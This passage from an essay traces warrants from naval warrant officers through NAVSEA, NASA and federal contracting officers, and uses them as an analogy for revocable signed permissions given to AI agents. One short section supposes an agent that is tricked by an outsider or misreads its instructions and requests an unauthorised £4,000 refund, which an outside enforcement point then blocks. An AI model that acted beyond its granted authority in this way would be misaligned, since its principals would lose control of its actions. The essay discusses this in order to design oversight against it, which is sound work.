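# Warrants for AI agents: limited, revocable technical authority without command

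## Warrants, commissions and command

A warrant is a written grant of authority over a named technical field. The body that issues it can take it back, and it gives the holder no general right to command. Navies issued warrants to the specialists who kept their ships afloat and working, and engineering agencies and government purchasing offices later adopted documents of the same kind. Some software designers now use the word for signed permissions that they give to AI agents, programs that choose and carry out actions on someone's behalf. How much of the human institution carries over to a holder of that sort is an open question, and it helps to know first what a warrant did for people. (A search warrant, by which a judge permits the police to search a place, shares the name and little else.)

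### Masters and captains

The distinction between warrants and commissions began with the division between a ship's crew and the soldiers aboard. According to the Navy Department Library's *Warrant Officer*, five English ports began furnishing warships to King Edward the Confessor in 1040, in exchange for privileges, and sent crews whose officers were a master, a boatswain, a carpenter and a cook. These men sailed and maintained the ship. Soldiers came aboard under captains to do the fighting and had no part in running the vessel. Reilly's *History of Warrant Officers in the US Navy* describes a similar arrangement for the Middle Ages and the Renaissance. When war threatened, the crown took over merchant ships and their crews and put soldiers aboard under a knight or nobleman, who had overall command. He took his orders in the sovereign's name and held the king's commission. The master, who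 was in charge of navigation and shiphandling, held a warrant.

According to the U.S. Navy's history of the rank, captains and lieutenants had begun to take over the running of the ships by the fifteenth century, and in time they became naval officers rather than army ones. The two kinds of document stayed in use after the original reason for them had gone. A captain in the permanent navies of the late seventeenth century belonged to the sea service, but he still worked alongside a master, who was the ship's navigator and most experienced seaman. By then ships also had a carpenter for the hull and masts, a boatswain for the rigging, sails, anchors and cables, and a gunner, a post added in the 1500s when ships began to carry heavy cannon.

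According to the U.S. Navy, a warrant set a skilled man apart from the enlisted seamen and gave him lawful authority over them, without the responsibility of command. Seamen had to obey a boatswain because he held a warrant, not because he knew rigging.

Commissions originally came from the monarch and, in the eighteenth century, from the Admiralty, which directed the navy, according to HMS Richmond's *Naval Warrant Officers*. Sources disagree about who issued warrants. The same page says it was the Navy Board, which handled the navy's day-to-day civil administration. The U.S. Navy says it was the Admiralty, while Reilly says the Admiralty issued them to boatswains and masters and the Navy Board to the specialists who came later. A surviving warrant suggests why the accounts differ. *In-letters and orders received by the Navy Board* includes a warrant of 30 October 1693 in which Lowther and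 Priestman appointed William Boyce, late boatswain of the bomb vessel Serpent, to be boatswain of a new ship building at Shoreham. The secretary to the Admiralty Board countersigned it. Both bodies were probably involved in such appointments, with the Admiralty ordering them and the Navy Board carrying them out.

The catalogue entry for Boyce's warrant gives a man, a trade and a ship but lists no duties. The same is true of two entries from 27 May 1697. One, in the same series, records that Priestman, Rich and colleagues made Edward Searle master gunner of a ship at Portsmouth. The other records that Priestman, Rich and Houblon made Richard Boaks master carpenter of another ship at Deptford.

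A warrant officer could give many orders within his trade. HMS Richmond describes a personal crew who worked under him, such as boatswain's mates or gunner's mates. Reilly adds that many warrant officers in the American navy of the Revolution headed departments and answered only to the captain. The warrant gave them no say over the ship's movements and activities. A carpenter could order his mates to repair a damaged mast, but the captain decided whether the ship should chase, fight or run for port.

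In the Restoration navy, some warrant officers had narrower authority than a captain but often held it for longer. According to a reader's summary of J. D. Davies's book *Gentlemen and Tarpaulins*, posted on the Pepys Diary website, captains and lieutenants held their commissions only while their ships were in service, which could be only weeks. The master, surgeon and chaplain left at the same time, but the boatswain, gunner, carpenter, purser and cook stayed when the navy laid the ship up in harbour, and formed the core of the crew that guarded and maintained her.

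### A line that kept moving

The Royal Navy gave warrants to some officers who enforced discipline, so the division between warrants and commissions did not always match the division between technical work and command. The boatswain was responsible for discipline on board as well as for ropes and anchors, and the master-at-arms, whose whole job was discipline, also held a warrant. The National Archives' *How to look for records of... Royal Navy commissioned and warrant officers* places warrant officers as a class below commissioned officers and above ratings, the ordinary sailors, so the warrant marked a social and disciplinary rank as well as a trade.

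The American record is even messier. In 1775 the Continental Congress had a committee issue commissions to officers from third lieutenant upwards and warrants to everyone below. Surgeons and chaplains therefore held the same kind of document as boatswains, and Reilly remarks that responsibility seems not to have been a factor. Congress later moved whole occupations from warrants to commissions, including pursers in 1813. Midshipmen held warrants until 1862, although they were training to become lieutenants and were not permanent technical specialists. Some masters commanded ships, under the title of master commandant.

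The distinction was less clear in practice on small ships. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article on the Royal Navy's officer structure, warrant officers of the seaman branch usually had specialist duties, but on small ships they did everything other officers did, including keeping watch on the bridge. During the Second World War, the gunner of such a ship was often its only regular officer apart from the captain and perhaps the first lieutenant, yet he still ranked below the least experienced reserve sub-lieutenant. After the war, the navy gave these men commissions, and it later trained their successors as general officers first and technicians second. British warrant officers today are a different group. They are the most senior of the "other ranks" and hold a warrant but no commission.

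In the United States, most warrant officers also hold commissions. Under the U.S. Code's *Warrant officers*, the President appoints the four upper grades, the chief warrant officers, by commission. Officers in the lowest grade are appointed by warrant unless the secretary of the service concerned chooses to use commissions. Under the National Guard Bureau's *Warrant Officers Federal Recognition and Related Personnel Actions* (2026), refusing to accept a commission is cause for immediate separation from the Army National Guard.

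These officers may also command. The U.S. Army's *Army Command Policy* (2025) defines a commander as a commissioned or warrant officer who, by grade and assignment, exercises primary command authority over a unit or territory. No civilian except the President may command, although the policy lets the Army put one in general supervision of an installation, such as Dugway Proving Ground. This nearly reverses the old positions of warrant officers and civilians. Warrant officers' jobs have stayed narrow, though their legal status has become general. Army University's *Warrant Officer Overview* describes them as single-specialty officers whose careers advance within a technical field rather than through larger and larger commands.

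Two American services have tried doing without warrant officers. The Navy began phasing them out in 1959, reasoning that new, very senior enlisted grades and "limited duty officers", who were commissioned specialists with wider responsibilities, had made them redundant. By the Navy's own account, this failed because the senior enlisted men lacked the statutory authority to carry out warrant officers' duties, and the limited duty officers typically held managerial posts too far from the technicians to supervise them directly. In 1963 a board recommended bringing warrant officers back.

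The Air Force announced its own phase-out of warrant officers in the same year. According to Maxwell Air Force Base's *Warrant officers in the Air Force have long history*, the service saw them as an unnecessary layer of supervision, and officials later concluded that senior sergeants could do the same work. The last one on active duty retired in 1980. Wile (2026), in *The Air Force Brought Back Warrant Officers After 45 Years*, reports that the secretary of the Air Force announced in February 2024 that the rank would return for computing, to supply purely technical experts outside the usual path of command. The first class of 30 graduated that December, as Air Education and Training Command's *First Air Force warrant officers graduate, prepare to enter force* records, and by September 2026 there were about 245.

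The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Guidance Memorandum Reimplementing Warrant Officers* (2026) limits the first new warrant officers to two career fields, one in communications and information technology and one in cyber operations. A unit commander who wants to post one outside the specialty has to apply in advance for an exception. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meet Two of the Air Force’s Newest Warrant Officers*, the new officers teach and mentor but, unlike sergeants and junior officers, do not write performance reports on enlisted staff.

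This is decent evidence that large technical organisations find a use for real, narrow authority, but it does not prove that they need it. The Air Force managed for more than four decades without warrant officers, and the Navy's reversal was partly due to how American statutes happened to distribute powers among ranks.

### The terms

Titles have changed meaning so much that only a definition by function is very useful. A *warrant* is a written, revocable grant of authority over a named field, with stated limits and an identified issuer and holder. The *issuer* is the person or body that grants it, or the system that signs it on their behalf, and the *holder* is the person or software that receives it. A *commission* is an appointment to general office, which normally makes an officer eligible to command. To command a unit, the officer also needs an assignment that puts it in his or her charge.

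*Command* is the right to set aims, direct others, choose between competing aims and accept risk for the organisation. *Technical authority* is the right to set, apply or waive technical requirements in a field, whatever the holder's place in the chain of command. A ship's carpenter with the right to declare a mast unfit has technical authority. The captain exercises command by weighing the carpenter's finding against the threat from an enemy in sight and answering for the decision. A *principal* is the person or organisation that an agent acts for and gets its authority from.

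Authority also differs from ability. A grant of authority determines what someone may do, while skill, tools and access determine what they can do. The Navy's planners in 1959 confused the two. They had senior enlisted men who were expert enough for the work, but found that expertise did not give these men the legal power to do it. With software, the problem is more often that a program can act without authority. A program that holds an administrator's password can erase a customer database, whether or not anyone has authorised it to touch one. A high score on a skills test shows that a program could do a job, which is a reason to consider giving it authority, but the score does not itself authorise the program to act.

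### From paper to software

An *AI agent* is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools. The model only produces output, mostly text. To act, it writes a *tool call*, a structured request such as "refund £40 on this order", and the program around the model passes the request to the system that can carry it out. A *token* is a digitally signed record that states a permission. The signature lets the receiving system check who granted the permission and whether anyone has altered the record since. An *enforcement point* is a component outside the model that compares the requested action with the warrant and allows or refuses it. Because this check happens outside the model, a model that has misread its instructions or been tricked by an outsider can still request a £4,000 refund, but cannot make the payment unless the enforcement point allows it.

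Designers who call such tokens warrants took the idea from computer security, where researchers have worked since the 1960s on unforgeable records that name an object and what the bearer may do with it. The naval comparison is an analogy made after the fact, and the centuries-long use of warrants for boatswains is no evidence that a signed token will restrain a language model. But the human record shows what had to be true for limited grants of authority to work among people, and each of those conditions can be checked for software.

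### The argument for the model

The case for giving AI agents warrants comes down to five premises:

1. Technical authority can be separated from command.
2. Its limits can be written so that others can check them.
3. It can be withdrawn in time to matter.
4. The holder remains the thing that was vetted.
5. An identifiable person or body stays answerable.

If all five hold, an organisation can let an agent act with real authority in a technical field while people keep command. If one fails, the damage depends on which one it is. An agent whose authority nobody can withdraw quickly might still be acceptable for work that is easy to undo, but it is hard to defend using an agent that no one is answerable for in any work that affects other people.

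The naval history is most relevant to the separation of technical authority from command, which it supports with qualifications. Masters and captains shared ships for centuries on roughly those terms. The separation broke down where there were too few commissioned officers, as in the small ships of the Second World War, because somebody had to take the watch and a competent specialist was available. Any organisation that uses capable agents with few people around them should expect similar pressure to give the agents command.

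The old warrants are a poor guide to written limits. Judging by the catalogue entries, they could be very short, because everyone on board already knew by custom what a carpenter did and did not do. An enforcement point cannot rely on custom, so someone has to write down, in a form it can check, every limit it is to apply.

The sailing navy was slow to withdraw authority. The National Archives holds the Admiralty's "black books", which from 1741 to 1815 listed commissioned officers guilty of misconduct whom the navy was not to employ again. Such a list takes effect only at the next appointment, long after the voyage on which the misconduct happened. The navy could tolerate the delay partly because a captain was aboard to deal with a bad gunner. Software ought to withdraw authority faster, since an enforcement point can refuse the very next request. But an agent may make hundreds of requests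 before a person notices that something is wrong.

The navy examined candidates for some warrants, and certificates for masters who passed survive from as early as 1660. It never had to consider whether the holder would remain the same, because the man who passed the examination was the man who went to sea. The company that supplies an AI agent, however, can replace the model inside it overnight without changing the agent's name, account or token.

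The old paperwork did most to support the premise of answerability. Boyce's warrant identified him, the two men who appointed him and the secretary who countersigned it. If the rigging failed, the boatswain could be blamed, and so could the officials who had chosen him. A token can record its issuer and holder just as exactly, but the holder is a program, which no court martial can try, so someone else has to bear the responsibility that Boyce bore himself.

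## Technical warrants in the US Navy and NASA

Masters and carpenters worked alongside captains largely by custom, so the sailing navy is only loose evidence that technical authority can be separated from command. Two American agencies have since put the separation in writing. The Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which designs, buys and maintains the US Navy's ships, gives individual engineers *technical warrants* over fields such as welding or explosives. NASA briefly did the same after it lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003. These warrants are unrelated to naval rank. They let an engineer say no to a manager whose project is late or over budget, but the manager stays in charge of the project.

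### The Navy's warrant holders

The Navy has been reorganising its warrant system since late 2025. Before then, a NAVSEA warrant holder set the technical standards for one field, checked that people followed them and answered for the result. Burchett (2022), in *NAVSEA Technical Authority and the CAD/PAD Technical Warrant Holder*, describes his own warrant, which covered small explosive and propellant charges for uses such as firing a pilot's ejection seat. He had worked with such devices since 1984, became the warrant holder in 2017 and had a warranting letter dated November 2019. His work included updating old specifications, taking part in design reviews, judging hazards with other warrant holders and monitoring proposals to change the devices or extend their service life.

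Burchett's specialty covered many programmes. Other warrant holders were chief engineers of shipyards or estimated costs independently of the programmes concerned. A ship design manager led the engineering of a single programme and, according to Lind's *Engineering and Technical Authority Overview* (2019), answered to both the technical and the programme chains of command. So some NAVSEA warrant holders were closer than others to the people they were supposed to check.

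NAVSEA defined the technical field of a warrant before choosing who would hold it. A proposal for a new or altered field went to a deputy warranting officer, who oversaw a broad technical domain, and then to the chief engineer for approval. When a post became vacant, the deputy found a candidate, who wrote a self-appraisal and went before a review board. Only the chief engineer could appoint the candidate.

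Warrant holders relied on many other people. Lind reproduces a chart for the warrant over non-ferrous metals and their welding that lists more than twenty supporters, including Navy laboratory engineers, contractors and a researcher at the University of Virginia. Burchett told his audience that his was "an impossible job without your contributions".

NAVSEA kept warrant holders independent of programme managers because the managers answer for cost, schedule and performance. An engineer who reports to a programme manager has a motive to accept a doubtful weld when rejecting it would delay the ship. Warrant holders therefore reported through the deputies and the chief engineer to the head of NAVSEA, while programme managers reported through programme executive officers to an assistant secretary of the Navy.

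Burchett traces the arrangement to a 1997 memorandum from NAVSEA's commander and justifies it with a list of disasters, including the loss of the submarine Thresher in 1963 and a 1967 rocket accident on the flight deck of the carrier Forrestal that killed 134 people. Columbia is also on his list, but it cannot have prompted the system, because NAVSEA's *Virtual SYSCOM Engineering and Technical Authority Policy* (2003), which defined the holders' authority, is dated 3 February 2003, two days after the shuttle broke up.

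The warrant holders' funding was less separate from the programmes than their reporting lines were. Lind says their duty was to maintain standards "as resourced by Programmatic Authority". Under NAVSEA's *Technical Standards Policy* (2021), the chief engineer had independent funds for standards that served several programmes. Programmes and the fleet helped to pay for standards that served only one of them, and for the tests needed to justify a changed requirement. A manager could not overrule an engineer's standard but, by declining to fund a test, could leave the engineer with little evidence for changing it.

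### When engineer and manager disagreed

Under NAVSEA's 2021 policy, the programme manager chose which standards to impose on a contractor and adapted them to the programme, with the technical authority's concurrence. The manager also needed approval to depart from a standard. The two sides were to work together and make sure they understood the risks before anyone approved a departure, but the policy's passage on departures does not specify who decides if they disagree. Because the manager needed the technical authority's agreement, a refusal left the matter unresolved until one of them conceded or went to a superior. The dispute could then go up through each side's superiors, eventually reaching the Secretary of the Navy.

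On many questions the holder only advised. *Technical Authority*, an article from NAVAIR, the Navy's aviation command, describes how somebody asked, when schedules were under intense pressure, whether demagnetising new ships was worthwhile. The treatment is thought to make a ship much less vulnerable to mines, but it takes time and money. NAVSEA put the question to its warrant holders. Their team studied the data, wrote a paper and briefed the fleet's decision-makers, and the Navy kept the treatment.

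The engineers in this case had no power to order the treatment. They made sure that the people with that power knew what they would be giving up, as a carpenter might have reported on a mast. But the story comes from the Navy's public affairs staff, who had little reason to pick a case that the engineers lost.

### Columbia and NASA's warrants

Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of insulating foam had damaged the heat shield on its left wing during launch. All seven astronauts died. NASA's safety offices might have pressed the issue, but their funding came from the programmes they were checking. This limited how much they could check and gave their staff some reason to agree with the managers who paid for the work.

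The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) called for an independent technical authority to take charge of the shuttle's technical requirements. Only this authority could grant a *waiver*, which is permission to proceed when a requirement has not been met. It would also analyse hazards, verify readiness for launch and decide what counted as an anomaly. That last power mattered because shuttle managers had come to regard falling foam as a maintenance problem. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

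The board required a detailed plan for all this before the shuttle flew again, but the authority itself did not have to be in place by then. Two months after the board reported, Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, explained to a congressional committee how the Navy ran SUBSAFE, the submarine safety programme that followed the loss of Thresher. His engineering post at NAVSEA held the authority over the programme's technical requirements.

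NASA's chiefs of engineering and safety were still working out the details in May 2004, according to Government Executive's *Safety assessments released on four NASA projects* (2004). By then the agency had opened a separate NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which investigated technical problems and had the power to stop a flight. The center had handled 49 requests in six months, some from senior managers and at least two from anonymous tipsters.

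Under the warrant system, NASA's Administrator delegated authority to the chief engineer, who issued warrants to individuals rather than to posts. Some warrants covered a system, such as the shuttle orbiter, its propulsion or the International Space Station, and others covered an engineering discipline across the agency. Within that area, the holder set the requirements and approved any waiver or other departure from them.

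NASA's policy made warrant holders independent by barring them from taking money from a programme's budget or reporting to a programme manager. They and their helpers instead charged their work under the warrant to a common pool that headquarters funded.

A warrant holder's authority equalled a programme manager's only on questions of human safety. If the two disagreed about whether something was safe, either could take the dispute to headquarters. The manager still ran the programme and balanced its schedule against its costs. The warrant holder could argue against a design for being inelegant or wasteful, but could not block it on those grounds.

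Each holder recruited a network of "trusted agents" around the agency to collect and analyse data. NASA let holders delegate this work but still held them accountable for anything a trusted agent missed. The agents charged the pool for the hours they spent on warrant work. For the rest of the week they worked for the projects and reported to people whose decisions they might have to question.

### Into the engineering line

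The warrants did not persuade everyone that NASA had changed. In August 2005, seven of the 26 members of the group reviewing the shuttle's return to flight published a dissent. Crippen, Daniel and colleagues (2005), in *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, warned that judging the board's recommendations one at a time could give a misleading impression of accomplishment. According to Harwood (2005), in *Task group panelists blast space shuttle management*, they blamed poor leadership, persistent cultural problems and an erosion of engineering rigour. These complaints went well beyond the warrants, but they concerned habits, which an agency can keep even after issuing every warrant it planned.

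Michael Griffin, who had become NASA's Administrator earlier that year, began to replace the warrants after the first return flight. He explained the new arrangement to the agency's executives by email in the spring of 2006. Griffin still wanted technical authority to be separate from programme management. He described a programme manager as someone who had to meet requirements for funding, safety and schedule and could not change them. Within those limits, the manager decided how to spend the money and what the mission would include.

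Before a flight, Griffin wanted certificates from three sources. The technical authority certified that the requirements, if met, would support safe operations. The programme manager certified that the programme had met them. The safety office certified that the manager had complied. The people who wrote the requirements therefore did not vouch for compliance, and the manager could not vouch for it alone.

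NASA abolished both system and discipline warrants and moved their powers to the engineering departments of its centres and to a chief engineer for each project. A requirement now belonged to the organisation responsible for the discipline rather than to one person. NASA argued that this put authority with the engineers already doing the work and made clear who was responsible. It also wanted to strengthen the engineering departments, because it had come to think that it lacked broad technical expertise.

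NASA kept the separate line of authority, which now ran through the directors of its centres to the Administrator. Safety offices kept control of their own requirements and could waive them. NASA gave some of the discipline holders' other work to new "technical fellows", senior experts who would look after a discipline across the agency but hold no technical authority.

The move probably brought both gains and losses. Engineers in a department that supports a project know the project's hardware better than outsiders do and hear about problems sooner. They also spend more time with people who want to launch on schedule. NASA gave its reasons for the change but did not measure whether flights were safer under either system, so the fact that it replaced the warrants does not prove that they had failed.

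Griffin also had to stop technical authority from spreading. In a second email he complained that some engineering staff believed they owned all requirements, including those for what a mission should achieve. He wrote that they could argue their case, but the programme and mission managers had the final say unless the Administrator's office overruled them, which would be "a big deal". A shortage of officers had pushed specialists on small warships into command, whereas some NASA specialists were seeking authority over managers' decisions even though there was no shortage of managers.

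### Two hundred simulated programmes

While the warrants were still new, NASA asked a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to help assess them. In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) built a computer model of the shuttle programme and added a warrant system to it. Their method, *system dynamics*, represents an organisation as quantities that change one another over time, often in loops. For example, successful launches raise managers' expectations, which increase the pressure to launch more often. The model combined nine smaller ones, covering topics including launch rates, ageing shuttles, safety staff, and the workload and credibility of the warrant holders.

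The group ran the model 200 times. Each run simulated 1,000 months of the programme, using random values within 30% of a baseline for the inputs that described the warrant system.

The warrants succeeded in more than 75% of the model's runs. In these runs, a single score for their effectiveness and credibility quickly reached its maximum. It then fell slowly as people came to see safety as a solved problem and moved resources to more urgent work, before levelling off. Risk stayed low for a long time. In the other runs, the score rose in much the same way at first but then collapsed, and serious incidents and accidents became frequent.

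The collapses began where the warrant holders had too few staff, too little money or too little support. *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Dulac, Owens and colleagues, 2007) also lists a lack of power over operational decisions as a cause. Problems then arrived faster than people could investigate them. Trusted agents, who already had project work to do, kept up for a while by working faster, and later by investigating less thoroughly. Poor investigations led to poor repairs, which caused more incidents that needed investigating. Eventually neither the agents nor the warrant holders could deal with each case in time.

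Accidents persuaded the simulated managers to spend more on safety, but by then the holders had lost so much standing that they could do little with the extra spending. In these runs, the overwhelmed staff granted so many waivers to keep the shuttle flying that the authority became the main source of the exceptions NASA had created it to control.

The growing number of waivers was a poor warning sign because it became noticeable only once risk was already rising fast. The number of open investigations rose along with the risk and gave earlier warning. Dulac and colleagues also suggested watching whether the best engineers still wanted to be warrant holders, since employees know which jobs carry prestige. They saw a use for spreading technical decisions more widely, because so many cases had to pass through so few people. NASA's 2006 change went in that direction, although Griffin gave other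 reasons for it.

The trusted agents were a weak point even without overload. The holders had their own budgets and managers to shield them from a project's deadlines, but the agents who supplied them with information did not. Even a fully independent holder could decide wrongly because an agent had played down a problem in the agent's own project. The quality of the holders' decisions also depended heavily on safety analyses by NASA and contractor staff outside the warrant system.

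These results come from a model, not from measured accident rates. The 75% figure is the share of runs that went well when the modellers varied the inputs they chose by the amount they chose. A different baseline or a wider range could have given a different share, so the figure does not mean that a real warrant system has a three-in-four chance of success. The runs also covered more than 80 years, far longer than the shuttle flew. The 2005 paper connects the late accident that interrupts the successful runs with ageing equipment, but the 2007 report explains that the researchers inserted an accident near the end of the simulations. The model's mechanisms are more useful than its percentages, because a reader can check each step against experience of real organisations.

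### Money, information, standing and appeal

A warrant could make an engineer formally independent, but the engineer still needed the means to use that independence, most obviously money. Safety funding was easy to lose because cuts to it go unnoticed while things are going well. An earlier, simpler version of the MIT model led the group to conclude that an organisation should examine safety most closely when it seems most successful. NASA's common pool protected a warrant holder from an impatient project manager, but it could not protect the holder if the whole agency became complacent about safety.

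A warrant holder also had to be well informed. Dulac and colleagues warned that holders might not hear about existing problems, in which case a short list of open investigations would look reassuring without showing that there were few problems. They proposed comparing the list with figures from NASA's separate problem-reporting database. At least two people sent tips to the Engineering and Safety Center anonymously, which suggests that such outside sources were worth having. An AI agent with a warrant to approve designs would have the same weakness if the project team chose which test results it saw.

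Standing was harder to supply than money. Formal equality with a programme manager did little to help a warrant holder whose colleagues saw the job as unimportant. NASA planned to pay its senior technical fellows on a par with its executives, which addressed their prestige but gave them no authority. In a later model, built with the help of interviews with 44 NASA employees, Dulac and colleagues found that giving safety staff more influence over decisions made the finished system much safer, with a slight increase in cost and development time. This result is also simulated, but it suggests that managers may overestimate how much money and time a strong technical voice will add to a project.

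Even a respected engineer will sometimes lose an argument he or she should have won, so engineers needed a way to appeal. The MIT group wanted the appeals process to cover complaints about the safety process itself too, for cases where the ordinary channels had stopped working. An appeal is only useful if the person hearing it can decide against the project and has reason to consider doing so. NASA's disputes went to headquarters, where the technical and programme reporting lines met.

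An organisation can keep technical authority separate from command if it accepts the extra time and expense. The US Navy has recently become less willing to do so. In March 2026 it named five "portfolio acquisition executives", each solely responsible for a group of related purchases, in addition to one it had created in December. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy unveils acquisition reform, establishes five more PAE organizations* (2026), Jason Potter, the official in charge of Navy acquisition, told reporters that the executives would have "most technical authority", which had previously belonged to NAVSEA and its sister commands. He did not want them to "have to check with other three stars", meaning vice admirals.

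The U.S. Navy's *Navy Reshapes Warfighting Acquisition System* says that the executives are to trade off cost, schedule and performance, giving priority to getting equipment into service quickly. Seapower's *Navy Advances Acquisition Reform Strategy* (2026) reports that the Navy appointed three more executives in May, and that about 70% of the commands' technical, contracting and maintenance functions, with their staff, will move to the executives. Jamison's *Navy Establishes PAE Maritime for Shipbuilding Oversight* (2026) reports that the executive for surface ships and aircraft carriers had reached what the Navy calls initial operational capability by July.

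A serious argument for the reform is that it is hard to hold a manager to account for a delay caused by someone in another chain of command. Vice Admiral Seiko Okano, one of the reform's leaders, complained that programme managers had controlled very few of the things that determined their success. But wherever technical authority moves to the new executives, the official who hears an engineer's objection will also be responsible for delivering the ship on time.

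## Contracting officers' warrants and the people who rely on them

A NAVSEA engineer's warrant mattered mainly to colleagues, who could ask the chief engineer's office what it covered. Contracting officers, who sign the US government's contracts, use their warrants in dealings with outsiders. A company selling generators to an air base needs to know whether the person signing the order can commit the government to pay for them, but it is outside the base's chain of command and can't find out that way.

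Only contracting officers may sign, administer or terminate contracts for the government. Each gets this power from a written Certificate of Appointment, which officials call a warrant. The rules are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which the government is rewriting, and the new text is in the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul*. According to the law firm Wiley's notice, *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), virtually all federal agencies have adopted the rewrite through temporary departures from the official code, and on 23 June 2026 the council published a formal proposal covering these rules. The Department of Defense (DoD) told its officers to use the new text from 1 February 2026.

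Until a final rule takes effect, the code keeps its old wording and numbers. For example, the rule on certificates is FAR's *1.603-3 Appointment* in the code but section 1.403-2 in the rewrite. The rule on termination is 1.603-4 in the code and 1.403-3 in the rewrite.

### What the certificate contains

A certificate names one person and carries the signature of the official who appointed them. It must also list any limits on the officer's authority, except those already in law or regulation, so a supplier can read the whole certificate without learning every limit.

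The Federal Highway Administration's rules show how much detail an agency could add. Under FHWA's *Contracting Officer Warrant Program* (2008), which the agency cancelled in 2017, each certificate was numbered and listed the kinds of authority it granted, a dollar ceiling for each, and any other restrictions. One class of warrant went up to $50 million but covered only construction and the services of architects and engineers. Managers were to set the lowest ceiling that would let the officer do the job. The officer had to display the certificate prominently in the office.

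The Air Force issues warrants at five fixed levels, described in its *MP5301.603-90 Selection, Appointment, and Termination of Appointment of Contracting Officers*. One level is the simplified acquisition threshold, the amount up to which agencies can use shorter purchasing procedures. It has generally been $350,000 since October 2025.

| Ceiling | Contracting experience | Other main requirements |
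|---|---|---|
| Zero dollars (administrative actions only) | One year | None |
| Simplified acquisition threshold | One year | None |
| $5 million | Two years | Professional certification and a written test |
| $25 million | Two years | The same, plus vetting designed by the appointing official |
| Unlimited | Two years | Certification, the test, a bachelor's degree and a board interview |

Under defence rules, most officers with limited warrants also need a degree to sign for more than the simplified acquisition threshold. The test is open-book, with 25 questions in two hours and a pass mark of 80%. A correct answer that cites the wrong regulation gets half marks, and a wrong answer gets none even if it cites the right one. For an unlimited warrant, a board of at least five people then asks at least ten questions, mostly about realistic scenarios.

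An "unlimited" warrant is unlimited only in dollar amount. Before signing a contract, an officer at any level must make sure it meets all legal requirements, the necessary officials have approved it, and funds are available. The Air Force also issues warrants for a single function, such as closing out finished contracts, and the certificate must state that restriction.

### How an appointment ends

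An agency normally ends an appointment by letter, although a certificate can contain terms that end it automatically. The usual reasons are reassignment, departure from the job and unsatisfactory performance. The Navy and Marine Corps rule, NMCARS *5201.603-4 Termination*, adds failure to follow procurement law and no longer needing a contracting officer. A warrant issued for a contingency operation, such as an overseas deployment, is valid only while the officer is assigned to support it, and the Navy still has to terminate the warrant in writing when the officer leaves. The Air Force can also suspend a warrant until the officer shows proficiency.

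No agency can end an appointment retroactively. Suppose an officer with a $5 million warrant properly signs a $4 million contract on Monday, and the agency withdraws the warrant on Tuesday for poor work. Monday's contract still binds the government. Otherwise an agency could escape a purchase it regretted by backdating the withdrawal, and a supplier who had checked the officer's certificate on Monday could not have relied on it.

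The rule does not help a supplier whose contract the officer signs on Wednesday. The officer has no authority by then, even if the supplier saw a valid certificate the week before. FHWA reduced this danger by asking for the original certificate back and marking it "CANCELLED", but a photocopy made earlier would still have looked valid.

### Signing past the limit

The officer with the $5 million warrant may not sign a $6 million order for generators, and the Air Force uses almost exactly this example in its rules. Signing the order anyway would not produce a valid contract for the first $5 million, because the ceiling determines which contracts the officer may sign. The Air Force applies the ceiling to the value of the action the officer is signing. Read literally, this would let the same officer sign a $4 million contract and later a $2 million addition to it, so anyone who writes a money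 limit also has to decide what counts towards it.

The generator company may have had good reasons to trust the officer, who had the right job title, an office on the base and a genuine warrant. Lawyers distinguish actual authority from apparent authority. *Actual authority* is what the principal has granted, expressly or by implication. *Apparent authority* exists when the principal's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that an agent has authority, whether or not the agent does. The officer has actual authority to sign for up to $5 million. If the officer worked for a private company, the supplier could argue that the officer had apparent authority to sign for $6 million.

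That argument generally fails against the US government. The leading case is *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1947. The Merrills, Idaho farmers, applied to the federal corporation to insure 460 acres of spring wheat. They told its local agents that they were sowing 400 of those acres on land where they had already planted winter wheat, and the agents assured them that the whole crop qualified. Drought then destroyed most of the crop, and the corporation refused to pay because its published regulations excluded wheat resown in this way.

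The Court accepted that the Merrills had reasonably believed they were insured, but ruled against them by five votes to four. It held that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that an official has exceeded his authority, even if the official does not know its limits. The main reason was that Congress decides how to spend public money, and an official's mistake should not enlarge what Congress has allowed. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, thought it absurd to expect farmers to know what was in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its regulations, and said that a farmer who tried to read it all would never have time to plant a crop.

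The Court ruled similarly in 1990, in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond*. A Navy welder who had retired on a disability pension followed a Navy office's outdated advice about how much he could earn, and lost six months of payments. The Court held that the bad advice could not entitle him to the money because no statute authorised the payments.

The government still refuses to pay some contractors under these rules because they dealt with an unauthorised agent. NAVSEA's *SUPSHIP Operations Manual* (2021), written for the offices that supervise Navy shipbuilding, lists such refusals among the most common problems when employees other than contracting officers try to bind the government.

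### Approval after the fact

The generator company's best hope is *ratification*, in which an official with the necessary authority approves the agreement afterwards. The FAR allows this for an "unauthorized commitment", meaning an agreement that fails to bind the government solely because the person who made it lacked authority. The head of the contracting organisation may ratify the agreement or delegate the decision to someone no lower than the chief of the contracting office.

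If the base has accepted the generators, the agency can consider ratification. The approving official's own authority must cover a contract of this kind and size, and the contract must be one that would have been proper if an authorised officer had signed it. A contracting officer must find the price fair and reasonable and recommend payment, and the agency's lawyers must agree. The money must be available now and must have been available when the original officer signed.

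If the generators are still in the factory, the company's position is worse, because the government has neither accepted supplies nor received a benefit. The rewritten rule appears to make this problem harder to overcome. Crowell & Moring's *FAR Part 1 Crosswalk*, a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, shows that the old rule also covered cases in which the government "will obtain" a benefit. The old rule also let agencies proceed without their lawyers' agreement, which the new text does not. An authorised officer could instead sign a new contract for the generators, but the agency is not obliged to buy them.

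An agency may ratify a commitment that meets every condition, but the rule doesn't require it to, so ratification mitigates the *Merrill* rule mainly for suppliers that the agency wants to pay. If the agency declines, the supplier can pursue a claim through other procedures, but it has already delivered the goods and may have to pay lawyers to recover their price.

### If the buyer were a company

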